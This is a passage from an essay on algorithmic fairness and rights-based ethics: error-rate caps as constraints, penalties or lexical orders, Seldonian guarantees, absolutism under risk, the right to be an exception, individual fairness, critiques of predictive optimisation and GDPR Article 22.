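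A deployer could face a milder version of this choice. Suppose a hospital that used model A for a year would collect data that five other hospitals could use to cut their minority error rates from 40% to 15%. The hospital should use A if the aim is to minimise the number of patients who face a high error rate, but it should not use A if its own patients have a right not to face such a rate, even though more patients elsewhere will then face one.

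Philosophers call theories with such constraints deontological, and absolutist if nothing can justify breaking the constraint. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, adds that a constraint usually applies even when breaking it now would prevent one from breaking it more often later. For example, one ought not to tell a lie now even if that is the only way to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. Nozick left open whether side constraints could be broken to prevent a catastrophe.

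John Rawls gave the best-known reason for not simply adding up gains and losses. It makes sense for one person to have a painful operation now to be healthier later, because she gets the benefit herself. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls complained that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society and so fail to take seriously the distinction between persons. Nozick made the same complaint. Under model A, 45 people in the majority avoid an error and 25 different people in the minority suffer one, so nobody enjoys the net gain of 20.

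In *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, Mougan and Brand (2023) present a stronger version from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that whatever is good is good for someone. If we take something from Eve because Adam would enjoy it more, Adam is better off and Eve is worse off, but things have not improved for anyone else.

This is a weaker objection to model A than it might seem, because B also benefits some people at the expense of others. If we could never impose a loss on one person for another's gain, we could reject D but would have no way to choose between A, B and C. A critic of A therefore needs to say what each person has a right to. A right to a correct prediction would be too strong, since even B gives 15 members of the minority a wrong one. A 20% cap gives each person a weaker right, the right not to belong to a group with more than a 20% chance of error.

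### A constraint, a penalty and a lexical order

There are at least three ways to put this cap into an objective. Write $R(h)$ for the average error of model $h$ and $r_g(h)$ for the error rate of group $g$, both in percentage points. The closest to Nozick's side constraint is a hard limit:

$$\min_h\; R(h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_g(h) \le 20 \;\text{ for every group } g$$

A penalty term instead adds a charge for each point by which a group's error rate exceeds the cap. With a charge of 0.15 the objective is

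$$\min_h\; R(h) + 0.15 \sum_g \max(0,\; r_g(h)-20)$$

A lexical order ranks models the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. It ranks them first by the total points by which groups exceed the cap, and by average error only when those totals are equal.

The table applies the cap and the penalty to two populations. The minority makes up 10% of people in the first, as before, and 1% in the second. The error rates within each group are the same in both populations.

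| Model | Within the cap? | Average error, 10% minority | With penalty | Average error, 1% minority | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 8.5 | 11.5 | 5.35 | 8.35 |
| B | Yes | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| C | Yes | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| D | Yes | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

When the minority is 10% of the population, all three methods select B. When it is 1%, the constraint and the lexical order still select B, but the penalty method selects A. The penalty on A is 3 points in both populations, because A exceeds the cap by 20 points in both. Using A instead of B lowers average error by 2 points in the first population, which is less than the penalty, and by 4.7 points in the second, which is more. A gives a member of the minority the same 40% chance of error in both populations, but under the penalty method her protection depends on how many other people would gain from removing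 it.

Raising the charge above 0.25 would prevent the choice of A among these four models, however small the minority is. But suppose the engineers find a version of A with a majority error rate of 2% instead of 5%. With a 1% minority and a charge of 0.25, its total is 7.38, so it beats B. The deployer would need to recalculate the charge for each new model, whereas the cap would rule out this one without adjustment.

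The difference between a constraint and a penalty is easy to miss in practice. Naser (2025), in *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning*, writes that deontological systems enforce inviolable constraints, but one of the paper's methods for making a model obey logical rules adds a weighted penalty to the training loss. In another of the paper's tests, on a different kind of rule, the violation rate fell from 38.3% to 3.0%, which is a large improvement but does not make the rule inviolable.

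Choosing the size of a penalty is also difficult. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with invented data on job applicants from two groups. Aptitude averages 1 in one group and −1 in the other, and an applicant's résumé score is their aptitude plus random noise. The most accurate prediction of aptitude is two-thirds of the résumé score. It therefore underrates the first group by a third of a point on average and overrates the second by the same amount, even though the data are unbiased and the groups are the same size.

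Thomas and colleagues found that reducing this gap from 0.67 to below 0.1 on average required a penalty weight of about 4.9. They found this weight by simulating many more datasets than a real employer would have. An employer could decide what gap to tolerate, because the gap is in the same units as the predictions, but would have little idea whether the right weight was 0.5 or 5.

### When no model is permissible

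If the hospital lowers its cap to 12%, every model exceeds it for at least one group, so the constraint rules out all of them. The penalty method still selects B when the minority is 10% of the population, with a total of 10.95 against 12.7 for A. The lexical order also selects B, because B exceeds the cap by 3 points in total, while C exceeds it by 4, 2 in each group. If the order compared the largest excess instead of the total, it would select C.

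A rights theorist who accepted the 12% cap would conclude that the hospital may not use any of these models without patients' consent. The hospital could look for a better model, leave diagnosis to its doctors, or ask patients to accept the higher risk, since people can usually waive their own rights. A utilitarian would compare the models with what happens if the hospital uses none. Suppose its doctors, working alone, misdiagnose 18% of patients in each group. Refusing to use B would then cause 75 more errors per thousand patients and raise the minority's error rate from 15% to 18%. If all errors did equal harm, the utilitarian would use A rather than B, and breaking the cap would matter to her only if it had further bad effects, such as making patients avoid the hospital.

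The rights theorist can accept more errors, because a side constraint limits what the hospital may do, not the total number of errors. This position is hard to defend when the people it harms include those the cap is meant to protect. A right to an error rate no higher than a competent doctor's would be more plausible, and it would permit B here and still exclude A.

A lexical order always yields a choice, but it gives absolute priority to tiny differences. A fifth model with error rates of 12% for the majority and 14.9% for the minority would rank above B, because it would exceed the 12% cap by 2.9 points instead of 3. Yet for each thousand people, it would make 18 more errors in the majority and only 0.1 fewer in the minority. The problem is limited because the cap applies to the majority too.

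Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, identifies another problem with ranking some goods above any quantity of others. Given modest assumptions, such a ranking conflicts with the principle that we may ignore people whom the choice does not affect when comparing two outcomes.

### Whether every constraint has a price

Critics object that a side constraint only hides a trade-off. A cap reduces accuracy, they argue, so whoever imposes it must think the protection is worth the lost accuracy. Lagrange multipliers can be used to calculate how much accuracy is lost by tightening the cap slightly.

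The method is easiest to follow if the deployer can mix models. Suppose it uses A for a randomly chosen fraction $q$ of people and B for the rest. With a 10% minority, the average error is $10.5 - 2q$ and the minority's error rate is $15 + 25q$. To find the best mix under the 20% cap, multiply the amount by which the minority's rate exceeds the cap by an unknown number $\mu$, the Lagrange multiplier, and add the result to the average error:

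$$(10.5 - 2q) + \mu\,(15 + 25q - 20)$$

Increasing $q$ changes this expression at a rate of $-2 + 25\mu$, which is zero when $\mu$ is 0.08. The best permissible mix uses A for a fifth of people, which brings the minority's error rate to exactly 20% and the average to 10.1%. Raising the cap to 21% would allow an average of 10.02%. The multiplier equals this saving of 0.08 points, so it measures how much lowering the cap from 21% to 20% raises the average error rate.

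The objection is therefore right that constraints involve trade-offs. But the deployer does not choose the rate at which one group's errors are traded for the other's, and that rate changes with the facts. With a 1% minority, the same calculation gives a multiplier of 0.188. Switching from A to B causes 1.8 extra majority errors for each minority error it prevents when the minority is 10% of the population, and 19.8 when it is 1%. Someone willing to accept five majority errors to prevent one minority error would choose B in the first case and A in the second. A deployer who keeps to the cap accepts whatever the rate turns out to be, so no fixed rate explains its choices.

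Sometimes no penalty would lead to the same choice as a cap. Suppose the deployer cannot mix models, and its engineers find a new one with error rates of 9.2% for the majority and 20% for the minority. Its average error is 10.28%, the lowest of any model within the cap. If a penalty on each percentage point of minority error replaces the cap, the new model beats A only if the penalty is above 0.089 and beats B only if the penalty is below 0.044, so it is not the best choice under any penalty.

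The objection is more convincing when applied to how the hospital chose its cap. If it settled on 20% because 12% seemed to sacrifice too much accuracy, it did trade accuracy against protection, and then committed itself to the result. To avoid this, a rights theorist needs a reason for the number that doesn't depend on how much accuracy is lost. The error rate of a competent doctor might provide one.

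### Guarantees with a chosen probability

A model can be within the cap on the hospital's sample of patients and exceed it for those who come later. Thomas and colleagues proposed a way to limit this risk. Their algorithms must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the model that algorithm $a$ produces from them, and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour. For the cap, $g$ would be the minority's true error rate minus 20%. The user chooses $\delta$, the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm will return a model that breaks the limit. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

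Their regression algorithms split the data in two. They use one part to find a promising model and the other to test whether there is enough evidence that it respects the limit. They return the model if it passes and "no solution found" if it fails.

Suppose model B gets 15% of the minority wrong in the test data, and the hospital sets $\delta$ at 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools that Thomas and colleagues use, adds a margin of

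$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

to the observed rate, where $n$ is the number of minority patients tested. With 100 patients the margin is 12.2 points, so the true rate could be as high as 27.2% and the algorithm returns no solution. B passes only with about 600 patients. If the minority is 1% of all patients, a random sample would have to include about 60,000 people to contain that many. An approximation based on the normal distribution would need only about 140 minority patients, but it makes the guarantee approximate too. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions "quasi-Seldonian".

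They tested the approach on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, using nine entrance exam scores to predict average grades in the first three semesters of university. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two versions of the new algorithm kept the difference between men's and women's average prediction errors within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability.

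In another experiment, algorithms predicted whether a student's grade point average would be above 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one definition on new data. The Seldonian algorithms satisfied all five without much loss of accuracy, but often returned no solution when they had little data.

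The last experiment used a simulator of human metabolism to adjust insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. The standard algorithm's objective penalised low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma and death, but the algorithm still often proposed treatments that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could safely improve on the initial treatment after one to five months of data. This is better evidence for the safety test than for using constraints instead of penalties, because the standard algorithm chose whichever treatment looked best without allowing for uncertainty in its estimates. A penalty combined with a similar test might have worked well too.

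The research group extended this work to other measures of risk. UMass' *AI Safety Research* lists a 2021 paper on estimating, with high confidence, how much the results of an untried policy would vary. This matters in diabetes treatment, for example, where a policy that works well on average could still cause dangerous swings in blood sugar.

Returning no solution was harmless in the diabetes experiment because the patient kept the initial treatment. It would be more harmful in a hospital whose only alternative was an overworked doctor with a higher error rate. An algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy the guarantee, so the guarantee's value depends on what people do when the algorithm returns none.

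### Absolute prohibitions and risk

An absolutist who thinks breaking the cap is always wrong must explain why a limit that allows a 5% chance of breaking it is acceptable. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) argues that absolutists have no good answer to questions like this.

A prohibition on violating rights would rule out nearly every act if it covered any risk of a violation, and would be useless if it covered only acts certain to violate a right, since we are almost never certain. The natural compromise is to forbid acts whose probability of violating a right exceeds some threshold. Tarsney sets out Smith and Jackson's counterexample to this, in which two skiers on different slopes are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. In the example, killing a deliberate attacker to save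 others is required, killing an innocent person is always forbidden, and nobody knows whether either skier is acting deliberately.

Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. The theory seems to require shooting the first skier, and also the second, because each risk is below the threshold. But it seems to forbid shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%.

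Tarsney replies that absolutists should judge each choice separately and give no independent verdict on the pair. If a marksman could kill both skiers with one bullet, or either one alone, he would still be making two choices with a single movement. Tarsney concedes the awkward result that whether the marksman may kill both depends on whether he could have killed just one. If the only options were to kill both with one bullet or neither, there would be one choice with a 15% risk, and shooting would be forbidden.

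The same problem arises for a company that runs 14 hospitals. If each hospital independently has a 5% chance of using a model that breaks the cap, the chance that at least one does is about 51%. On Tarsney's view, the company could go ahead if it decided for each hospital separately, but perhaps not if it had to adopt one policy for all 14. Whether the decisions are made separately or together seems a poor reason for treating patients differently. The company could instead limit the total risk to 5% by allowing each hospital about 0.36%. For model B, each hospital would then need to test about 1,130 minority patients instead of 600. Someone must still decide whether the 5% limit applies to a hospital, a company or a whole country.

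Another complaint about thresholds is that they are arbitrary. Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, the principle that we should reject an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. His example is a man with tickets to a big game who may have promised to help a friend paint her house. From best to worst, the possible outcomes are keeping a promise, enjoying the game with no promise to break, painting with no promise to keep (only slightly worse than the game), and breaking a promise.

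If there is a 50% chance that he promised, painting dominates going to the game. Painting gives him a 50% chance of the best outcome and no chance of the worst, while the game gives him no chance of the best and a 50% chance of the worst. If the chance that he promised is 49%, neither option dominates, because the game has a 51% chance of an outcome at least as good as enjoying it without breaking a promise, and painting has only a 49% chance. In this simple case, then, painting dominates only if the chance that he promised is at least one-half.

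This improves on picking a number, but a threshold of one-half is far too lax for serious wrongs. Tarsney admits that a judge should worry about a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. He treats the result as a minimum, to which absolutists could add stricter principles for some constraints. A hospital that set $\delta$ at 5% would easily meet this minimum, but dominance would give it no reason to prefer 5% to 1% or 20%.

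The other replies correspond closely to the formal structures above. An infinite penalty for violations makes any risk of one infinitely bad, so a near-certain violation counts as no worse than a remote possibility. A lexical order that put the probability of violation first would sacrifice any amount of accuracy to reduce that probability slightly. Barrington discusses ignoring sufficiently small chances of wrongdoing, which lets absolutists give useful guidance, though many small chances can add up to a large one. A penalty term avoids these problems by treating violations as very bad but not infinitely bad, but Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what made deontology distinctive.

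### Kantian fairness metrics

Mougan and Brand approach rights through Immanuel Kant, whose principle that we must never treat people merely as means Nozick also used to explain side constraints. They argue that most measures of fairness are utilitarian because they depend on a model's errors, which are consequences. As Kantian alternatives they recommend measures that depend only on how the model treats people:

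- demographic parity between groups
- counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have got the same prediction had she belonged to another group
- individual fairness, which requires similar predictions for similar people

By their count, 12 of the 14 group measures in one survey depend on errors. They also see a practical advantage in the alternatives, because a bank without repayment data on rejected applicants cannot calculate some of its error rates but always knows what it predicted.

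This classification is doubtful. A utilitarian has no reason to want equal error rates for their own sake, so measures that compare error rates are not utilitarian merely because they concern results. Demographic parity is also an odd choice for Kantians, because it concerns the proportion of each group that receives a favourable decision. A bank could achieve it by refusing a reliable applicant just to equalise the proportions, which looks like treating her as a means. Mougan and Brand themselves warn against merely meeting a quota, and give demographic parity as the example. Card and Smith instead classify demographic parity as a requirement on outcomes, and see rules such as individual fairness as somewhat deontological. Counterfactual and individual fairness seem closer to rights, because a single person can complain that a model violated them.

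Mougan and Brand's main case comes from a 2021 investigation by the news organisation The Markup into mortgage lending in the United States. A Black couple in North Carolina had high credit scores, six-figure incomes and more than enough savings for the deposit, but a lender refused them because one of them was a contract worker. Mougan and Brand say the lender should have considered the couple's whole situation instead of reducing them to one characteristic. This is persuasive, but the refusal looks wrong partly because the couple would probably have repaid. That objection is about an error, so a measure that ignored errors could not fully capture it.

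### Who sets the limits and what happens when they conflict

Card and Smith object that deontologists cannot justify the particular constraints they propose, and that obeying those constraints will sometimes lead to worse results. The separateness of persons is a reason to have some constraints, but it does not determine whether a cap should be 15% or 20%. However, Card and Smith also acknowledge that no way of valuing outcomes is acceptable to everyone, and that arguing for one is a political act. If so, the lack of an agreed justification counts against the total that utilitarians maximise as well as the constraints that deontologists propose.

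Perhaps some limits should be settled through politics. According to Card and Smith, the researchers who proposed individual fairness suggested that public deliberation should determine which people count as similar. In the Seldonian framework, by contrast, the user defines undesirable behaviour and chooses $\delta$. Thomas and colleagues wanted doctors and other experts to be able to do this without training in statistics. They say the framework cannot prevent harms the user never considered. It also gives no special status to the people the predictions concern, so a bank could use it to guarantee that a model won't reduce profits.

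A cap that the deployer can lift whenever it becomes expensive gives patients or applicants very little protection. It works as a right only if someone else, such as a court or a regulator, can enforce it. Even then, Card and Smith expect banks to pursue their own interests within the letter of any rule. A lender might meet a cap on a group's error rate by discouraging the less predictable members of that group from applying.

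Several limits can also be impossible to meet together. Suppose a parole board decides to detain at most 10% of prisoners who would not reoffend, and to release at most 10% of those who would. Depending on the threshold, its model can achieve error rates of 8% and 20%, 12% and 12%, or 20% and 8%. None of these meets both limits. A Seldonian algorithm with enough data would return no solution, but this result would not show the board which limit to relax.

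Nozick's distinction suggests that if the right not to be wrongly detained is a side constraint and preventing crime is a goal, the board should choose the first threshold, with error rates of 8% and 20%, even though it would wrongly release more prisoners than either alternative. When the board detains someone who would not have reoffended, the state itself imposes the harm, whereas a released prisoner is responsible for any crime he commits.

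One can respect all rights against interference by doing nothing. But if potential victims have a right to the state's protection, or patients have a right to treatment, doing nothing may violate those rights. Naser describes systems with absolute prohibitions at the top and weaker duties below them. People must weigh the weaker duties when they conflict, so these duties behave like penalty terms, and someone has to decide how much each one counts.

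## What a person can claim against a rule that is accurate on average

A cap on a group's error rate limits how many of its members a model may misjudge, but it gives the members who are misjudged no further complaint. The loan applicant discussed earlier was refused because the bank requires a 90% chance of repayment and its model estimated hers at 80%. That estimate is accurate for people with her income and debts, but it leaves out her years of rent payments, which would raise it to 95%. If she would in fact repay, what could she claim against the bank?

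A right to a correct prediction would again be too strong. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes that some outcomes may be impossible to predict, such as spur-of-the-moment crimes. If one person will have the outcome and another will not, a typical deployed model ranks the two correctly only 70% to 80% of the time. According to the chapter, there is no easy answer to how accurate a system must be before anyone may use it. The applicant may do better to object to how the bank reached its decision.

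### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that decision makers should not presume that an accurate rule suits everyone they apply it to. Deployers tend to presume this, which leaves each person to prove that the rule does not suit her. Under the proposed right, a decision maker would have to take due care to rule out that someone is an exception before using a model's recommendation to harm her, with more care required for worse harms.

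American courts already accept something similar for the most severe punishments. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the offender's character and record, and the circumstances of the crime, before imposing death.

Cen and Raghavan propose three factors for judging whether a decision maker has taken enough care. One is individualisation, which is how much relevant information about the person the rule uses. The bank's rule would be more individualised if it included rent. But more detail does not always help. If a hospital predicts a patient's health from similar past patients, adding her height and weight at every age leaves fewer similar patients to predict from.

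Uncertainty is epistemic if more information would reduce it, and aleatoric if nobody could remove it at the time of the prediction. Some of the bank's doubt about the applicant is epistemic, because her rent record would reduce it. Some of the remaining doubt may be aleatoric, since she might lose her job next year for reasons nobody can foresee.

The last factor is harm, which determines how much individualisation and certainty the decision requires. Cen and Raghavan imagine confining a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. Even a rule that used every fact available at birth would leave far too much uncertainty to justify the confinement.

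Greater average accuracy does not satisfy the right, because the improvement may come entirely from decisions about other people. If the bank halved its errors by collecting better data on the self-employed, it would still refuse this applicant for the same reason. The right also differs from a right not to suffer mistakes. A court that sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate it even when the coin happened to give the right answer. A careful decision that turned out badly might still respect it. The distinction matters because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a defendant in jail cannot prove that she would have appeared for trial.

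Cen and Raghavan apply the idea to Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors charged in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to lesser charges. The court consulted a risk score whose method was a trade secret and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score infringed his right to an individualised sentence, but the state's supreme court disagreed. It accepted the score's use of gender because this improved accuracy, and said that Loomis could have corrected any false information about himself. Cen and Raghavan reply that average accuracy did not show whether the score suited his case, and that checking the training data would have been an enormous burden for him.

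They also suggest a procedure for complaints, modelled on American employment law. The applicant would first argue that the bank had neglected one of the three factors. The bank could answer that doing better would have required significant resources or disproportionately harmed others. She could then propose a better procedure without those drawbacks. Her case looks strong, because asking for proof of rent payments would take few resources.

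The proposal is less clear about what should happen once the presumption is reversed. Cen and Raghavan say that a decision maker who is too uncertain should choose the less harmful option. This seems to mean releasing a defendant, although that may endanger other people. A loan applicant could lose a job if she is refused, but a loan she can't repay could ruin her. The right therefore gives her a stronger claim to a closer review of her application than to the loan itself.

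### Whether human judgement is any different

One objection is that people generalise too. A loan officer may distrust renters without having met most of them. The philosopher Frederick Schauer goes further and questions whether anyone can judge a person purely as an individual. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains his view with the example of a skilled driver who pays more for insurance because she owns a red sports car. Even if the insurer bases her price on recordings from a device in her car, it can interpret them only by comparing them with recordings of other drivers.

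If Schauer is right, the loan applicant's complaint should be that the bank ignored a relevant fact that would have put her in a different group, not that it generalised. Schauer thinks decision makers may leave out such facts when collecting them costs more than it is worth. The chapter responds that the bank and the applicant may disagree about whether a fact is worth collecting, and that people are often willing to supply the missing information themselves.

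Cen and Raghavan accept that humans rely on averages but think automated rules do more systematic harm. One employer may dislike a CV that another likes, whereas the same software will reject the same person everywhere. Suppose five lenders each have a 40% chance of wrongly refusing an applicant. The chance that all five refuse her is about 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 40% if they all use the same model. A human can also consider a fact nobody anticipated, while most models accept only a fixed list of inputs.

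Lenders could try to avoid shared mistakes by using different models. Engineers can often find many models, called the Rashomon set, that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, tested how much this variety helps when a healthcare programme has fewer places than qualified patients. They found that the models they could sample still tended to exclude the same people. One explanation they give is that biases in the data can make every good model treat some qualified people as risky. If no lender records rent, the applicant may be one of these people, and applying to five lenders will not help her much.

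The textbook chapter also argues that critics of human judgement should compare automated decisions with an organisation's procedures, not with one official's judgement. Loans, jobs and university places usually depend on these procedures, which include giving reasons and hearing appeals because individual officials are biased and hard to understand. Automation can remove these protections. In one system for deciding who qualified for a state-provided carer, a form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee.

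A person could make two other claims even if the prediction is accurate. The first is a claim to recourse, which is a realistic chance of changing the decision by changing something about oneself. Nobody can change their country of birth, and an applicant may be unable to afford a move to a neighbourhood that would improve their score. The second, related claim is that people should not be penalised for misfortunes outside their control. Many American states limit car insurers' use of events such as the death of a spouse, even though these may help predict insurance claims.

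### Similar treatment for similar people

A person who cannot show that a decision was wrong may still object that someone like her was treated better. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this complaint into a condition for training. It requires a metric $d(x,y)$, a number that expresses how different two people are for the purpose of a particular decision. The model $M$ gives each person a probability of each outcome, and for every pair of people it must satisfy

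$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, $D$ can simply be the difference between the two people's chances of approval. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. The deployer then minimises its expected loss among the models that meet it, which is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

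A strict cut-off usually breaks the condition. If one applicant has an 89% chance of repaying and another has 91%, they are 0.02 apart on a metric that uses this difference, but a cut-off between them makes the bank refuse one and approve the other. To meet the condition, the bank must approve people at random, with a probability that changes gradually with their chance of repaying. Jain and colleagues criticise strict cut-offs for a different reason: always choosing the top-ranked people hides many other selections that would serve the deployer equally well. They discuss weighted lotteries as an alternative.

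The condition protects people only in comparison with others. In the bank's earlier figures, a repaid loan earns it £1,000 and a default costs it £9,000. The bank can therefore expect to gain £500 by approving someone with a 95% chance of repaying, and to lose £1,000 by approving someone with an 80% chance. If the metric is again the difference in people's chances of repaying, these two applicants' chances of approval may differ by at most 15 percentage points. With one applicant of each type, the bank does best by approving the safer one 15% of the time and never approving the other. With three safer applicants for every riskier one, it does best by always approving the safer ones and approving the others 85% of the time. The riskier applicant's treatment therefore depends on how many safer people apply, which is odd if the condition is supposed to give her a right.

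The metric determines whether our applicant can complain at all. She is close to many people whom the bank approves if the metric treats years of rent payments like years of mortgage payments, but not if it uses only income and debts. Dwork and colleagues say that the metric should ideally express the truth about who is similar, and otherwise society's best approximation. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator or civil rights organisation to supply it. They admit that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available is one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

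The difficulty is partly moral, because facts about applicants cannot determine which of their differences should matter. Dwork and colleagues mention colleges that add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, which amounts to changing the metric. They also prove that the condition leads to similar approval rates for two groups only if the metric places the groups close together overall. Someone who attributes the distance between the groups to past injustice may therefore reject the metric.

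### A guarantee that no group loses by disclosing its data

Hospitals often record patients' sex, age and ethnicity, and a patient might reasonably expect that this information will not be used to give her group worse care. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, express this expectation in two conditions. Let $h_0$ be a pooled model that ignores group membership, $h_z$ the model for group $z$, and $R_z$ a model's true error rate in that group. For every group $z$ and every other group $z'$,

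$$R_z(h_z) \le R_z(h_0) \quad\text{and}\quad R_z(h_z) \le R_z(h_{z'})$$

When each group has its own model, rationality means that no group has reason to prefer the pooled model, and envy-freeness means that no group has reason to prefer another group's model.

In one example, a symptom pattern that usually indicates illness in one group usually indicates health in the other. The first group has slightly more records, so a single model trained on both groups fits the first group better. It is wrong about a third of the first group and two-thirds of the second. Requiring a single model to be equally accurate for both groups would make it wrong about half of each, whereas separate models would be wrong about a third of each.

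Separate models can also do harm, because each learns from fewer people. Ustun and colleagues prove that both conditions hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ if every group has at least

$$n_z \ge \frac{64\ln|\mathcal{H}| + 4\ln(2|Z|^2/\delta)}{\hat{\varepsilon}_z^{\,2}}$$

training cases. Here $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate models, $|Z|$ is the number of groups, and $\hat{\varepsilon}_z$ is the smallest advantage in training accuracy that the group's own model has over the alternatives. With 1,000 candidate models, two groups, a ten-point advantage and 95% confidence, each group needs about 46,000 cases. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives only a sufficient condition.

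Their method therefore splits the population into groups step by step and uses separate data to discard splits that seem to harm anyone. They tested it on five datasets, including COMPAS records, and none of the resulting sets of models showed a statistically significant violation on new data. On COMPAS arrest records, using a separate standard model for each of the six groups produced three violations. The new method used two models and produced none, but it improved accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points for any group.

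These results are weaker evidence of safety than they may appear, because the method keeps a split unless a test finds significant evidence of harm at the 10% level. If a group's new model made three extra mistakes in the test data and corrected none, there would be a 12.5% probability of getting a result that bad by chance, so the method would keep the split. Small groups therefore have to prove harm with very little data, which is the burden that Cen and Raghavan want to remove from individuals.

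The guarantee applies to groups, so it gives our applicant no claim of her own. A separate model for renters might correct 100 errors about them and introduce 50 new ones, including one about her. The guarantee also assumes that people want accurate predictions, but a defendant who will reoffend would prefer a model that wrongly classes him as low-risk. Ustun and colleagues recognise that their conditions suit medicine better than sentencing, although they tested them on COMPAS data.

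*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) aims to extend the guarantee against harm to people whose group membership has not been recorded, and to handle people who belong to several groups at once. This could help where the law or people's own reluctance prevents the collection of such data. It may also make the guarantee harder to check, because an outside auditor would still need to know who belonged to which group.

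### The case against optimising predictions about individuals

All these claims allow the deployer to keep predicting, as long as it does so in the right way. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) questions whether it should predict at all. "Predictive optimization" is the paper's term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. A college that admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades does this, while one that applies a minimum test score does not.

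Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of predictive optimisation, and examined eight important ones in detail, including COMPAS and the lending company Upstart. They argue that such systems should count as illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise. The abstract of the version they published in 2024 instead describes concerns that cause predictive optimisation "to fail on its own terms".

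Their most important objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model might correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is moving to another city, extra tutoring will not keep her. Decisions can also change the outcomes the model predicts, as when a higher interest rate makes default more likely. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a working paper, develops this objection and calls for researchers to study such systems as interventions rather than isolated prediction tasks.

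Another objection is that social outcomes are hard to predict. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a simple model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. A model may do even worse in a new place. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pretrial decisions, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the tool's thresholds lead to too many people being detained.

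Wang and colleagues' remaining objections concern labels that poorly measure what matters, unequal error rates, people who game the system, and the lack of a real way to appeal. Proper appeals would require explanations and staff to review cases, which would use up much of the money that automation saves. None of the eight systems seemed to offer an adequate appeals process. They also describe a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data. The Dutch government resigned as a result.

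Wang and colleagues report at least partial evidence for each of the seven objections in each of the eight systems. The partial evidence includes their own analysis and findings about similar systems. For COMPAS, they found concrete evidence for six objections and partial evidence for the seventh. For Upstart, they found concrete evidence for only one, although they point out that a secretive company leaves less evidence to find. Their survey shows that the objections are widely relevant, but it does not measure how much harm the systems do or whether human decision makers would do less.

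Jon Kleinberg and colleagues reasonably defend prediction by arguing that some decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, needs to know only whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues say they found no such case among the applications they studied. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang defend prediction by criticising the usual alternative. They found that American housing authorities gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rent burdens, which seems at odds with the main purpose of housing assistance. Choosing a target for prediction would at least have forced officials to state what they were trying to achieve.

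Wang and colleagues think the need for justification depends on whether the deployer is a public body, how serious the consequences are, whether people can go elsewhere, and whether the decision imposes a burden or offers an opportunity. By these standards, a defendant has a much stronger objection than a loan applicant who can try another bank. They suggest helping defendants get to court instead of punishing them for a predicted absence. For scarce opportunities such as college places, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they doubt lotteries would suit bail.

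### What European law grants as of late 2026

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The loan applicant could therefore show her rent records to a member of staff, but the bank would not have to change its decision.

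Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made these rights more useful. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated decision, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

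Article 22 is less useful to a criminal defendant, because the GDPR does not cover the work of police and criminal courts. A separate directive restricts solely automated decisions in that work, but it probably would not apply to a judge who reads a risk score before passing sentence.

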